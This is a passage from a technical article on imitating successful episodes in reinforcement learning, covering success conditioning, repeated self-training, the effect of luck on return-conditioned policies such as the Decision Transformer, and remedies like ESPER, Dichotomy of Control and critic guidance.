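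The equality holds separately in each state of a longer game. Suppose success in the small game means earning at least 4 points. Half of the episodes that go left succeed, and so do half of those that go right, so action-influence at the entrance is zero and the new policy still goes left three times in four. In both rooms, opening the large box always succeeds and opening the small box never does, so action-influence is 1 and the new policy always opens the large box. Its chance of success rises from 50% to 100%. Its average return is only 5, though the best route earns 8, because the success criterion treats 4 points and 8 points alike.

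### Why one round may change very little

Russo illustrates the main weakness with a two-armed bandit, a game in which the player pulls one of two arms once. Arm 1 succeeds 49.5% of the time and arm 2 succeeds 50.5%. Past players pulled each arm equally often, so they succeeded half the time overall.

Among the successes, 49.5% come from arm 1 and 50.5% from arm 2. The success-conditioned policy copies these proportions, and its success rate is

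0.495 × 0.495 + 0.505 × 0.505 = 0.50005

Always pulling arm 2 would raise the success rate by 0.005, but one round of success conditioning raises it by only 0.00005, or 1% of the possible gain. The action-influence is (0.005 / 0.5)² = 0.0001, which equals the relative improvement. The gain is small because success conditioning pulls each arm as often as successful players did, and nearly half of them pulled arm 1. This holds even with enough data to easily tell which arm is better.

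Russo proves that exact success conditioning never lowers the probability of success from any state, and that the relative improvement is at least as large as the action-influence in that state. The method fails by leaving the policy almost unchanged. Engineers can detect this without collecting new episodes by computing the chi-squared divergence from the old and new models' probabilities along existing successful episodes.

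This guarantee covers a perfectly fitted policy, but Russo also bounds the effect of imperfect training. If a policy's loss on successful episodes exceeds the minimum by Δ, its success rate differs from the perfectly fitted policy's by at most √(MΔ/2), where M reflects a mismatch between the states in the successful episodes and those the new policy visits. In text generation, M is 1 because each chosen token is added to the text without any outside randomness. An excess loss of 0.02 over a whole answer therefore changes the success rate by at most 10 percentage points.

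Limiting the chi-squared distance also makes it hard to make rare actions more likely. Suppose that the behaviour policy takes a promising action once in a million times, and that the limit on the divergence is 1. The new policy can then take the action about 0.1% of the time under chi-squared, compared with about 9.5% under the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a more common measure of distance between policies, when KL is averaged over the new policy's actions. TRPO averages KL over the old policy's actions, which penalizes dropping any action the old policy took. Chi-squared penalizes this less, so a policy can quickly drop common but unsuccessful actions even though it is slow to adopt rare ones.

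Training on failures as well as successes can speed up learning. In the bandit, arm 1 accounts for 50.5% of the failures, which is further evidence that it is worse. *Learning from Failures* (Sarangi and Sinha, 2026) adds a penalty whenever the policy's log-probability for a successful action does not exceed that for a failed one by a set margin. For single decisions, the paper proves that a large enough margin and enough weight on imitating successes do at least as well as success conditioning, and strictly better when the successful actions differ in their success rates. A margin that is too small can do worse. For games with several steps, the paper constructs a case where success conditioning does better at every setting.

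### Repeating the process approaches the maximum

Many training pipelines don't stop after one round. They use the new policy to produce fresh episodes, keep the successes and train again. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, study the repeated update

π_{k+1}(a | s) = π_k(a | s) · Q_k(s, a) / V_k(s)

where Q_k and V_k describe the policy after k rounds. They prove that the policy's value converges to that of the best policy using only actions that the initial policy sometimes takes. For a single decision, k rounds multiply each action's original probability by the kth power of its success rate and then rescale. In the example with three choices and graded returns, this gives:

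| Rounds | A | B | C | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 29% | 70% | 3.2 |
| 1 | 3% | 54% | 43% | 4.4 |
| 3 | 13% | 80% | 7% | 6.2 |
| 5 | 31% | 69% | 1% | 7.2 |
| 10 | 85% | 15% | 0% | 9.4 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 10.0 |

B gains most at first because it has a high return and was already fairly common. Its share later falls as A's grows, because each round multiplies the ratio of A's share to B's by 10/6. After k rounds, each original share has been weighted by its return to the kth power, which equals exp(k × log return). Repeatedly imitating successes is therefore a form of exponential weighting that gets steeper with every round.

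The result depends on what counts as success. If the designers counted every return of at least 6 as a success, the policy would choose A 3.3% of the time after one round and stay at that rate, because A and B would both succeed every time. The policy would maximize its success rate but not its return.

In the two-armed bandit, repetition closes half of the gap after 55 rounds, and after 230 rounds the policy pulls the better arm 99% of the time. For single decisions, Brun and Sun prove that the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best value grows only with log(1/ε), but the constant becomes very large when the second-best action is almost as good as the best. For longer tasks with discounted rewards, their bound grows as 1/εᵖ, where p depends on the task and can be arbitrarily large. These bounds are worst-case, so typical tasks may need fewer rounds. On the same tasks, value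 iteration, a standard method that computes the best policy from a complete model of the task, needs only on the order of log(1/ε) steps.

The convergence result has a precedent. Brun and Sun note that an older method, reward-weighted regression, has the same update. It imitates actions in proportion to the returns that follow them, and earlier work had proved that it reaches an optimal policy when all rewards are positive and the initial policy gives every action a nonzero probability. The new proof relaxes those conditions and shows how many rounds are enough.

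Both proofs assume that each round computes the update exactly. When it doesn't, training may fail, as Ng and Dodgson (2026) show in *Success Can Still Fail*. They repeatedly trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to delete disposable files without damaging anything else. Each round trained a fresh add-on to the same original model, using up to three recent collections of successful attempts and 500 fixed rehearsal examples. In all three runs, ordinary imitation of the successes stopped between rounds 6 and 8 because the model no longer produced enough successes to continue. After round 6, it succeeded on only 3.2% of test items.

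A modified loss from *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) did far better. It gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and it penalizes departures from the original model. With this loss, the success rate was 61.5% after round 6 and 92.3% after round 10. Ng and Dodgson also tried the down-weighting alone, which reached 22.2% after round 6. When they retrained on the data from those runs with the full loss, success averaged 66.8%. The collected successes were therefore good enough to learn from, and the poor results came largely from how the model was fitted to them.

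### Repetition with many different requests

Brun and Sun's theorem concerns a policy that always aims for the same kind of success, whereas upside-down reinforcement learning and its relatives issue many different requests, relabel each episode with what it achieved, and train one network on everything. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that repeating this latter process can make a policy steadily worse.

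Each round has two steps. First, pooling the data averages the policies for different requests. Training then reweights this average towards the actions that achieved each outcome. The reweighting improves the policy, but the averaging may worsen it by a larger amount.

One of their test problems has a "green" task that action 3 completes 40% of the time and action 1 completes 30% of the time. A "blue" task requires action 1. Suppose that a policy already does the best it can, always taking action 3 for green requests and action 1 for blue ones, and that it receives equal numbers of both. In the pooled data, each action makes up half of the total. Among the episodes that happened to complete the green task, action 3 accounts for

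(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 57%

The retrained policy takes action 3 for only 57% of green requests, and its success rate drops from 40% to 35.7%, then to 33.5% after another round. More data or a larger network would not help, because the network has learned the pooled frequencies correctly.

The problem is worst when different requests lead to the same states but call for different actions. It disappears if the program always issues the one request the user cares about. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that exact updates then lead to the best policy for that request. For several requests, they correct the averaging by training a second network to predict actions without the request as input. They divide the first network's probabilities by the second's to estimate how useful each action is for a given request, then use that estimate to reweight the previous policy for that request.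 On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, the correction improved results by a median of 3%. The median improvement was 149% when they skewed the actions in the data and 62% when they skewed the goals. The flaw may therefore go unnoticed in tests with balanced data.

The trouble in the green task depends on chance, because action 1 sometimes completes the task by luck. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a finite environment without chance, repeated training on many requests converges to optimal behaviour for those requests, given unlimited data. With chance, steady improvement is not guaranteed. The paper also shows that if the program trains only on episodes that achieved what it had requested, the method becomes reward-weighted regression, which converges but discards most of the data and learns more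 slowly.

### Imitating successes and REINFORCE

If a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, REINFORCE gives failures no weight and successes full weight, which makes it behaviour cloning on the policy's own latest successes.

Russo makes the connection exact. If ρ is the policy's overall success rate and τ is an episode, the average gradient over the successful episodes is

E[∇ log π(τ) | success] = ∇ρ / ρ

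REINFORCE follows ∇ρ, which points in the same direction as the gradient from training on successes. The two differ only by a factor of 1/ρ, which the step size can absorb. A program that takes one gradient step on its successes, discards them and collects new ones is therefore running REINFORCE. If it takes many steps on the same successes, only the first is a policy-gradient step. The later ones move the network towards π₊, the success-conditioned version of the policy that collected the data.

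The factor 1/ρ matters when a model works on many problems of different difficulty. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 50% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time, with 100 attempts at each. Pooling the successes typically gives 50 examples from the easy problem and one from the hard problem, and training on them follows the REINFORCE direction. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead averages the successes separately for each problem, so one hard success counts as much as all 50 easy ones together. This approximates maximizing the logarithm of each problem's success rate, and the approximation improves with more attempts per problem. On math problems, models trained this way needed up to 20 times fewer attempts than models trained with GRPO to have the same chance of at least one correct answer.

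A short derivation in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, following earlier work by Qin and Springenberg, explains why the later steps on old data are different. Let u be the new policy's probability of an episode divided by the old policy's. The new policy's success rate is the average of u × (1 if the episode succeeded, 0 if not) over the old policy's episodes. Since u is never less than 1 + log u,

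success rate ≥ average of (1 + log u) × (1 if success, 0 if not)

Imitating the successes maximizes the right-hand side, which is a lower bound on the success rate. At the start, u is 1 and the two sides have the same value and gradient. As the policy changes, the bound falls below the true success rate. In the two-armed bandit, the best policy would always pull arm 2, but it would never pull arm 1, which produced almost half of the recorded successes. The logarithm would then make the bound minus infinity, so imitation stops at 50.5%.

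### The line between imitation and optimization

These results make it hard to distinguish imitating success from optimizing reward by looking at the training loss. The same supervised loss gives a 1% step towards the best arm when used once on a fixed record, a near-maximizer when used for hundreds of rounds, and an ordinary policy-gradient method when the program collects new data after every step. How often the policy's own successes become its training data matters more than the loss. A developer who trains only on good examples, but keeps generating new ones with the latest model, is slowly maximizing whatever the success label measures, including any mistakes in the label.

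In theory, the policy can never adopt an action to which the initial policy gives zero probability, no matter how many rounds it goes through. This may matter little for a language model, which normally gives every possible token at least a tiny probability. In practice, the limit comes from sampling. If a model would produce a certain kind of answer once in a billion attempts and the developers collect a million, that answer will probably never enter the training data.

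A return-conditioned policy trained once on a fixed record is much closer to imitation than to maximization. A request for a rare, high return can change its behaviour a great deal, as the request for exactly 10 did, but the same network still chooses C when asked for 2. Training it repeatedly with ever higher requests, and keeping only the best episodes, moves it towards maximization. The Online Decision Transformer's Hopper policy also moved towards maximization when it largely stopped responding to low requests.

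## Skill and luck when outcomes are partly random

In the small game of doors and boxes, an episode that earned 8 points shows a reliable way to earn 8 points. When outcomes are partly random, an episode's return may be due to a lucky draw, and its label doesn't show whether it was.

Suppose a player chooses once between a safe action, which always gives 5 points, and a gamble, which gives 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. A policy is trained on recorded episodes in which players chose each action half the time. Every episode with a return of 10 contains the gamble, so a perfectly trained policy always gambles when asked for 10. It then averages 1 point, while the recorded players averaged 3, and more data would not change this.

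When asked for 5, the same network always takes the safe option and gets 5. When asked for 0, it gambles, because only the gamble ever returned 0. It therefore behaves the same way when asked for 0 as when asked for 10. A user who knew the odds would ask for 5, but users often request the highest return in the dataset, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) note in *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

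A target of 10 can be sensible in a longer game. If the player makes this choice twice, most of the episodes that return 10 contain two safe actions. A policy asked for 10 plays safe first about 85% of the time and averages 8.8 points. In the remaining 15%, it gambles first and then gambles again whether it wins or loses. After a loss, the target is still 10. After a win, the target drops to 0, and gambling is the only way to earn nothing more.

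### How much chance the guarantee allows

Brandfonbrener and colleagues extend their guarantee for games without chance to games with a little chance. Their theorem covers episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and it makes three assumptions:

- **Return coverage.** From every starting state, at least a fraction α of the behaviour policy's episodes earn the target return.
- **Near-determinism.** Each action in each state has one usual reward and next state, and something else happens with probability at most ε.
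- **Consistent targets.** After each step, the program subtracts the reward received from the target, as the Decision Transformer does.

The policy's average return then falls short of the target by at most

ε (1/α + 2) H²

The bound contains 1/α because accidents can account for a larger share of the episodes that earn a rare return. Suppose an episode has 10 steps and each step has a 0.001 probability of an accident, meaning an unusual outcome, so that about 1% of episodes contain one. If 10% of all episodes earn the target return, accidents can account for at most a tenth of those. If only 1% earn it, all of them may have needed an accident. The bound limits the shortfall to 1.2 points in the first case and 10.2 in the second. The second limit guarantees nothing, because the highest possible return is 10.

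The theorem also implies that, for some target, the policy's average return is within ε(1/α + 3)H² of the best possible. But α depends on the target, and this bound also becomes useless when the target is rare. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show with small bandit problems that the dependence on ε/α is unavoidable.

In one example, the only available action gives a reward of 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise, so a policy asked for 1 gets only ε on average. In another, one action always gives 1 − ε and the other gives 1 with probability ε. A policy asked for 1 chooses the riskier action, but the user can fix this by asking for 1 − ε instead.

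Their last bandit has no such fix. With ε = 0.01, the good arm pays 1 point 99% of the time and the bad arm pays 1 point 1% of the time. Past players chose the good arm only 1% of the time. In 10,000 pulls, the expected record looks like this:

| | Pulls | Paid 1 | Paid 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good arm | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Bad arm | 9,900 | 99 | 9,801 |

The data contain as many lucky wins from the bad arm as ordinary wins from the good arm. A policy asked for a return of 1 therefore pulls each arm half the time and averages 0.5, whereas always pulling the good arm would average 0.99. A policy asked for 0 pulls the bad arm almost every time. No other return occurs in the data, so no request produces the best policy.

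This failure is milder than the one in the gamble that pays 10. Asking for 1 in the bandit raises the average reward from 0.02 to 0.5, and imitating the new policy's successes would raise the good arm's share of pulls to 99% in the next round. In the gamble, asking for 10 makes the policy worse than the players it learned from, and it would stay worse if the request were repeated.

### Tests in games with chance

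This problem rarely shows up in the standard test sets for offline learning, because their simulated walking robots and Atari games are deterministic or nearly so. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) built three tasks with more randomness. They compared the Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning and with their own remedy, ESPER, which labels episodes with average returns.

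Their gambling task has three actions. One pays 5 or loses 15 with equal probability, one pays 1 or loses 6 with equal probability, and one always pays 1. The data came from 100,000 steps of random play. For a request of 1, the training data contain twice as many safe choices as lucky wins from the smaller gamble. A perfectly trained policy therefore takes that gamble a third of the time and averages

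⅓ × (−2.5) + ⅔ × 1 = −0.17

Every other recorded return does worse. A request for 5 leads to the larger gamble, which loses 5 on average.

In Connect Four, the policy played against a program that was optimal except that it failed to block the rightmost column 20% of the time. The first player can always force a win with correct play, but can also stack pieces on the right and win if the program fails to block. Paster and colleagues collected a million steps, half from a nearly optimal player and half from a player who only used the right column. The third task was a shortened version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. The policy earned 1 point for building a 128 tile, and the data consisted of 5 million steps of mixed random and expert play.

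The table gives each method's best average result over three training runs. The highest possible score is 1 in every task.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four result for the Decision Transformer is uncertain. The paper's table gives 0.80, but its text gives a limit of 0.2, which corresponds to winning 60% of games. A plain network with return labels scored 0.24. ESPER scores higher with either figure, but the comparison with Q-learning depends on which one is right.

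As the theory predicts, the return-conditioned policy did no better in the game 2048 when trained on all the data than when trained on 5% of it. ESPER also gave the user more control, with win rates from about 30% to 80% depending on the request.

### Raising the threshold for success

Developers who imitate only episodes above some return face the same problem, to a degree that depends on the threshold. A higher threshold separates good actions from mediocre ones more sharply, but it may also favour actions with erratic results. Russo gives a formula that separates the two effects.

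Let π₊ be the policy that imitates episodes in proportion to their scaled returns, and let π̃₊ be the policy that imitates episodes meeting some other criterion, such as a threshold. Write A(s, π) for the average advantage of π's actions in state s, measured by the true return. Then

A(s, π̃₊) / A(s, π₊) = √(Ĩ(s) / I(s)) × Corr(A, Ã)

I(s) is the action-influence under the true return, and Ĩ(s) is the same quantity for the chance of meeting the new criterion. The last factor, which Russo calls alignment, is the correlation between the actions' advantages under the two measures. A threshold helps if it increases influence by more than it reduces alignment.

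For the safe action and the gamble, the formula gives:

| Episodes imitated | Influence factor | Alignment | Gain over past average | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to return | 1 | 1 | +1.33 | 4.33 |
| Return of at least 5 | 1.23 | 1 | +1.64 | 4.64 |
| Return of at least 10 | 1.5 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The highest threshold has the most influence, and it lowers the policy's average return. This does not contradict Russo's proof that success conditioning never lowers the chance of success. Success here means earning 10, which past players did in 5% of episodes and the new policy does in 10%.

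Russo's larger example has 100 arms that past players pulled equally often. One arm pays 0.9 on average, with little variation. The other 99 average 0.5, but their payoffs cluster near 0 and 1, some more strongly than others. As the threshold rises, the average return first rises well above what return-weighted imitation achieves. It then falls below the past players' average, because the other arms produce more near-perfect payoffs than the 0.9 arm.

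A simplified version makes the turn easy to calculate. Let the special arm follow Russo's distribution, Beta(18, 2), and let all 99 others follow Beta(0.5, 0.5), from the middle of the range Russo used:

| Threshold | Special arm exceeds it | Other arm exceeds it | Special arm's new share | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost 100% | 50% | 2.0% | 0.508 |
| 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
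| 0.97 | 11% | 11% | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

Past players averaged 0.504, and weighting by return would raise that to 0.507. A threshold of 0.8 raises the average by more than twice as much, while a threshold of 0.99 lowers it by about 0.003. The best threshold depends on the whole distribution of payoffs for each action, which developers usually do not know in advance.

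### Why a request works as false evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a causal explanation of the mistake. It studies what happens when a program trained to predict someone else's behaviour starts to act on its own predictions. In its example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and results, but the records leave out where the prize was.

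The model predicts correctly when the expert chooses, because the prize is always in the box the expert opens. Now suppose the model chooses a box itself and, having no information about the prize, picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice like one of the expert's, it predicts with certainty that the prize is in box 1, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion.

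The remedy in probability theory is to distinguish observing an action from performing it, which statisticians write with a "do" operator:

- P(prize in box 1 | expert opens box 1) = 1
- P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = ½

Unlike the model's own choice, the expert's choice depended on where the prize was, so only the expert's choice is evidence of the prize's location.

Ortega and colleagues apply the same reasoning to policies conditioned on a goal or return. In the records, a return of 10 is evidence that the gamble won. At run time, the user types in the 10, but the policy still computes its action as though that return had been observed. It therefore acts as if the gamble will win, even though the chance of winning is still 10%. Russo writes that a policy that imitates successful actions "cannot re-create the luck" that made them succeed.

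The two examples need different remedies. Nobody in the gambling record knew the outcome in advance, so averaging the recorded returns for each action gives the correct values, 5 and 1. In the box record, the expert knew the outcome in advance and every recorded choice won the prize. Averaging would therefore give both boxes a perfect score, and a policy that relied on those averages would still overestimate its chance of winning. Correcting this requires knowing what influenced the recorded choices. Ortega and colleagues add that the problem shrinks when the policy's observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden factor.

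### Repeated requests in random environments

Upside-down reinforcement learning trains on its own episodes, but *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* proves that repeating this training does not always correct these errors. The paper's example lasts one step and has two possible end states, 0 and 1. Each action, also numbered 0 or 1, leads to the state with the same number with probability α and otherwise to the other state. The program requests each end state equally often.

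With α = 0.6, the best policy matches its action to the request and succeeds 60% of the time. Suppose training starts from this policy. The pooled data contain both actions equally often. Among the episodes that ended in state 1, action 1 accounts for

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 60%

The retrained policy therefore matches its action to the request only 60% of the time, and its success rate falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. The pooled actions remain evenly split, so every later round produces the same policy. If training starts from random choices, the success rate rises from 50% to 52% and stays there. "Diverge" here means failing to reach the best policy, since the results stop changing after one round.

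This is the pooling problem from Eysenbach and colleagues' green and blue tasks. The general proof covers environments where two requests have different best actions on the last step, but every action has some chance of fulfilling either request. More episodes or rounds cannot remove the error.

A little randomness does little harm in this example. With α = 0.99, the policy settles at a success rate of 98%, against a best possible 99%. More generally, Štrupl and colleagues prove that repeated training gives nearly optimal behaviour in environments close enough to a deterministic one, with explicit limits on the error. When training repeats without limit, the proof needs extra conditions, such as the deterministic environment having only one optimal policy. Mixing some uniformly random choice into the policy after each round removes the need for those conditions. This mixing resembles the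 constraint that keeps the Online Decision Transformer's actions varied.

When the environment is far from deterministic, the result of training can be unstable. Štrupl and colleagues give an example in which an arbitrarily small change in the environment's probabilities causes a jump in how often the trained policy fulfils its requests. Testing the method in a slightly inaccurate simulator could therefore give misleading results. The proofs help explain why the method did well on robot tasks with only slight randomness, even though Schmidhuber's original paper reserved this training loop for deterministic environments and proposed using expected returns for others.

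### Labels based on average outcomes

One remedy is to label each episode with the average return of its actions. In the gamble, wins and losses would both get the label 1 and safe choices would get 5, so the best action would have the highest label. Subtracting the value of the state, as Kumar and colleagues did for their advantage labels, is not enough. A winning gamble would get 10 − 3 = 7 and a safe choice 5 − 3 = 2, so the lucky episode would still have the highest label.

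Paster and colleagues prove a condition for when labels work. A policy with memory reliably achieves what its label describes only if the label carries no information about chance events:

P(next state | history) = P(next state | history, label)

where the history includes the actions taken so far. A label of 10 violates this, because it reveals that the gamble won. The label "gambled" does not.

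ESPER learns such labels in three stages. First, one network assigns episodes to groups, and a second network uses the group to predict the next state. Training adjusts the groups so that they help predict the player's actions but make the second network's predictions worse. The groups should therefore reflect what the player did rather than how lucky the player was. ESPER then calculates each group's average return and finally trains an ordinary return-conditioned policy on those averages. In a game without chance, each episode can form its own group and keep its original return. On nine walking-robot datasets, ESPER averaged 64.2 and the Decision Transformer 62.7, a difference well within the variation between runs.

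ESPER depends on a good model of how states change. Its two competing objectives make training sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and different runs may find different groups. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dichotomy of Control* that ESPER's check covers random changes of state but not random rewards. They also note that two very different ways of playing may have the same average return. A policy asked for that average would mix them, and might take the first half of one plan and the second half of the other.

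### Dichotomy of Control

Yang and colleagues replace the return label with a learned code z that summarizes the rest of the episode. The network learns to predict actions from the state, the history and z, subject to two constraints at every step:

- I(r_t ; z | history, s_t, a_t) = 0
- I(s_{t+1} ; z | history, s_t, a_t) = 0

I now denotes mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Once the history and current action are known, z must give no further information about the next reward or the next state, but it can still reveal which actions the player will take later. For the gamble, z could stand for "gambles" but not for "gambles and wins".

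Earlier methods also used learned codes and limited how much information the codes could hold. Yang and colleagues argue that such a limit applies equally to information about actions and information about luck, so a limit strict enough to exclude luck also removes useful information about the player's choices.

At run time, the program samples many possible codes, estimates the average return for each with a value function and gives the policy the one with the highest estimate, so the user no longer requests a specific return. Yang and colleagues prove that this estimate equals the policy's actual average return if training is perfect and the constraints hold exactly. They also assume that, given the history and action, rewards and next states have the same probabilities in the data as in the real environment. The prize-and-frog record breaks this assumption, because the expert always found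 the prize but an uninformed player would find it half the time.

The first test in Dichotomy of Control used 1,000 pulls of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bandit, with the good arm's failure rate and its share of past pulls both set to values from 10% to 50%. At every setting, return conditioning and cloning the successes chose the two arms with equal probability, while the paper's own method performed close to the best possible.

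The team also used FrozenLake, a grid of slippery ice where a player may slide sideways instead of moving as intended. The data consisted of 100 episodes from a trained player, with random actions mixed in. When 30% of the actions were random, Dichotomy of Control and the Decision Transformer performed similarly. At 70%, the Decision Transformer did little better than plain behaviour cloning, while Dichotomy of Control still found reasonable policies. Dichotomy of Control also beat the Decision Transformer on most of the simulated robots with added noise, with the largest gains on harder ones such as the humanoid.

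These gains require several more trained components: a network that produces the codes, one that enforces the constraints, a distribution to sample codes from and a value function. In practice, training only approximates the constraints, and engineers must choose how heavily to weight them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not solve stitching.

### Critic guidance

Wang and colleagues keep the user's target return and add a critic, a network that predicts the average return μ of an action and its spread σ. They train the critic first. The policy then learns to reduce two errors together:

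(recorded action − chosen action)² + α · w · ((R − μ)/σ)²

R is the return label, and α now sets how strongly the critic guides the policy. The weight w can penalize a predicted return below the label more heavily than one above it. The first part keeps the policy close to the data, and the second steers it towards actions whose average return is close to the requested return.

On 10,000 pulls of Yang and colleagues' bandit, this policy did almost as well as possible, while the ordinary Decision Transformer failed. But both arms in this bandit have the same spread, σ, so dividing by it does not affect which arm the critic scores higher. The division does matter when the choice is between a certain 5 and a 10% chance of 10. The gamble has μ = 1 and σ = 3, so for a request of 10 its squared error is ((10 − 1)/3)² = 9. Even if the critic wrongly gave the safe action a spread of 1, its error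 would be ((10 − 5)/1)² = 25. The critic would therefore push the policy towards the gamble, as would training on the recorded actions. With this formula, the user still has to ask for a return that some action achieves on average.

On the nine walking-robot datasets, critic guidance raised the Decision Transformer's average score from 77.7 to 82.4, and the policy followed most requests more closely. About 70% of the gain came from one Hopper dataset. These tasks have no random outcomes, so the improvement comes from better use of mediocre data. Only the bandit tests luck directly. The critic may overrate actions that are rare in the data. To limit this, Wang and colleagues stopped its training early and tuned the two settings that control how optimistic the critic and the policy are.

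## Requests for returns the training data does not contain

A user can request any return, but the training data contain only some of them. The recorded episodes in the small game of doors and boxes returned 2, 4 or 8 points, and nothing stops a user from asking for 20. In a state s, the average training loss is

L(s) = −Σ_g P(g | s) Σ_a P(a | s, g) log π(a | s, g)

The factor P(g | s) weights each return by how often it followed that state in the data. A return that never followed the state has zero weight, so the policy's response to it has no effect on the loss. If 20 is such a return, one network might go left when asked for it and another might go right, and both could have the lowest possible loss. Their behaviour depends on how they generalize, which depends on the architecture, the random initial weights and the responses they learned for other returns.

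Rare returns cause a milder version of the same problem. For episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that imperfect training costs a return-conditioned policy at most

(C / α) H² √(2L)

points. L is now the average loss above its minimum, and C limits how much more often the ideal return-conditioned policy visits any state than past players did. The return coverage α is the lowest probability, in any state, that past players went on to earn the target. Halving the coverage doubles the bound, and at zero coverage the bound guarantees nothing. More data helps slowly: halving the part of the bound that comes from limited data takes 16 times as many episodes. A simple, well-structured network may still do better than the bound suggests, because it can apply what it learns from low-return episodes to high-return ones.

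### Five kinds of unseen request

An unseen return is a target that never, or almost never, follows the present situation in the data. There are several ways to end up with one:

| Kind of request | Example in the small game |
|---|---|
| Above the best recorded return | 20 at the entrance |
| Between recorded returns | 6 at the entrance |
| Below the worst recorded return | 0 at the entrance |
| In the data, but not from this state | 3 at the entrance |
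| Out of range after earlier steps | 8 in the hall, after a wrong turn |

A policy asked for 20 may earn 8, the most the game allows. In the data, the highest label at the entrance goes with the right door, and the higher label in the cellar goes with the large box. A network that extends both patterns to 20 will earn 8, but nothing in training ensures that it will extend them.

The network goes left when asked for 4 and right when asked for 8. Suppose that when asked for 6, it goes each way half the time. On the left, the target of 6 is more than any box in the hall holds, and on the right the target becomes 7, which is closer to 9 than to 3. If the network opens the large box in both rooms, it earns 4 half the time and 8 half the time, for an average of exactly 6. A plot of average returns would match the request perfectly, although no episode earned 6. In a task with a continuous range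 of behaviour, such as running at different speeds, a network might actually learn to produce the values in between.

Requests below the worst recorded return are difficult for a different reason. There are usually many ways to do badly, and a low target doesn't specify which one to imitate. In the small game, a network asked for 0 might behave as it does for 2, and it could not earn less than 2 anyway.

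A return of 3 occurs in the data, but only in the cellar, so checking whether the target lies within the overall range of recorded returns would not detect the problem. The check has to compare the target with the returns that followed the current state.

The last kind arises even when the original request was reasonable. If a policy asked for 8 goes left by mistake, it enters the hall with a target of 8, but past players earned at most 4 there. A policy can also collect too much. In a game with no negative rewards, its remaining target can then drop below zero, although no recorded player had a negative return-to-go.

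### What the Decision Transformer did with high requests

Chen and colleagues varied the target return over a wide range and found that it was highly correlated with the average achieved return on every task. The two matched almost perfectly on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker. On Seaquest, a high enough target produced returns above the best episode in the dataset, which they took as a sign that the model can sometimes extrapolate.

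Their settings and raw scores make the Seaquest result less clear. The approximate best recorded returns below follow from the targets, which they describe as about one or five times the dataset's maximum:

| Game | Best recorded return | Target | Achieved on average | Cloning with no target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 90 | 90 | 77 | 41 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 17 | 10 |
| Qbert | 500 | 2,500 | 2,216 | 2,464 |
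| Seaquest | 290 | 1,450 | 1,129 | 969 |

On Seaquest and Qbert, the same network trained without any target also scored several times the supposed best recorded return, so the high target can't be the main reason for the high scores. A policy that copies its data shouldn't beat the best episode by so much, so points may be counted differently in the dataset's returns and the test scores. On Breakout and Pong, where the team asked for roughly the best recorded return, the return-conditioned policy fell somewhat short of it on average but did much better than cloning.

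The walking robots provide a cleaner test of requests for returns above those in the data. One dataset came from a mediocre policy that scored about a third as much as an expert. Chen and colleagues asked for expert-level returns on Hopper and Walker, and for about half that on HalfCheetah, where the lower request worked better. On a scale where an expert scores 100, the Decision Transformer scored 67.6 on Hopper, 74.0 on Walker and 42.6 on HalfCheetah. Plain cloning of the same data scored 63.9, 77.3 and 43.1, so asking for higher returns mostly produced behaviour that was already in the data.

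### When good episodes are too rare to find

Even a return that past players could have earned may be so unlikely that no realistic dataset contains it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct an example of this in which the game itself involves no chance.

The player's first move leads to one of two paths, and past players chose them equally often. On the better path, a certain action earns 1 point each time, but past players took it only 10% of the time. On the worse path, the corresponding action earns half a point, and past players took it 50% of the time. Any other action ends the rewards. To reach k points, a player therefore needs k good actions in a row on the better path and 2k on the worse one. Past players managed this with probabilities

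- better path: 0.1ᵏ
- worse path: 0.5²ᵏ = 0.25ᵏ

About 16 times as many players reached 3 points on the worse path as on the better one, so a policy asked for 3 points usually takes the worse path. It does the same for any other return that both paths can produce. To make the policy prefer the better path, the user must ask for more than the worse path's maximum of about H/2 points in a game of H steps. Past players earned that much in fewer than one in 10^(H/2) episodes, so with 20 steps the designers would need more than ten billion episodes to expect a single example.

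A value-based method needs far less data. The data has to include each action only once in each state, and about one episode in 20 includes the rewarded action on the better path. From those episodes, the method can calculate that repeating the action would earn a point every time. A return-conditioned policy learns only from the totals of whole episodes, and no recorded player repeated the action often enough to show that result.

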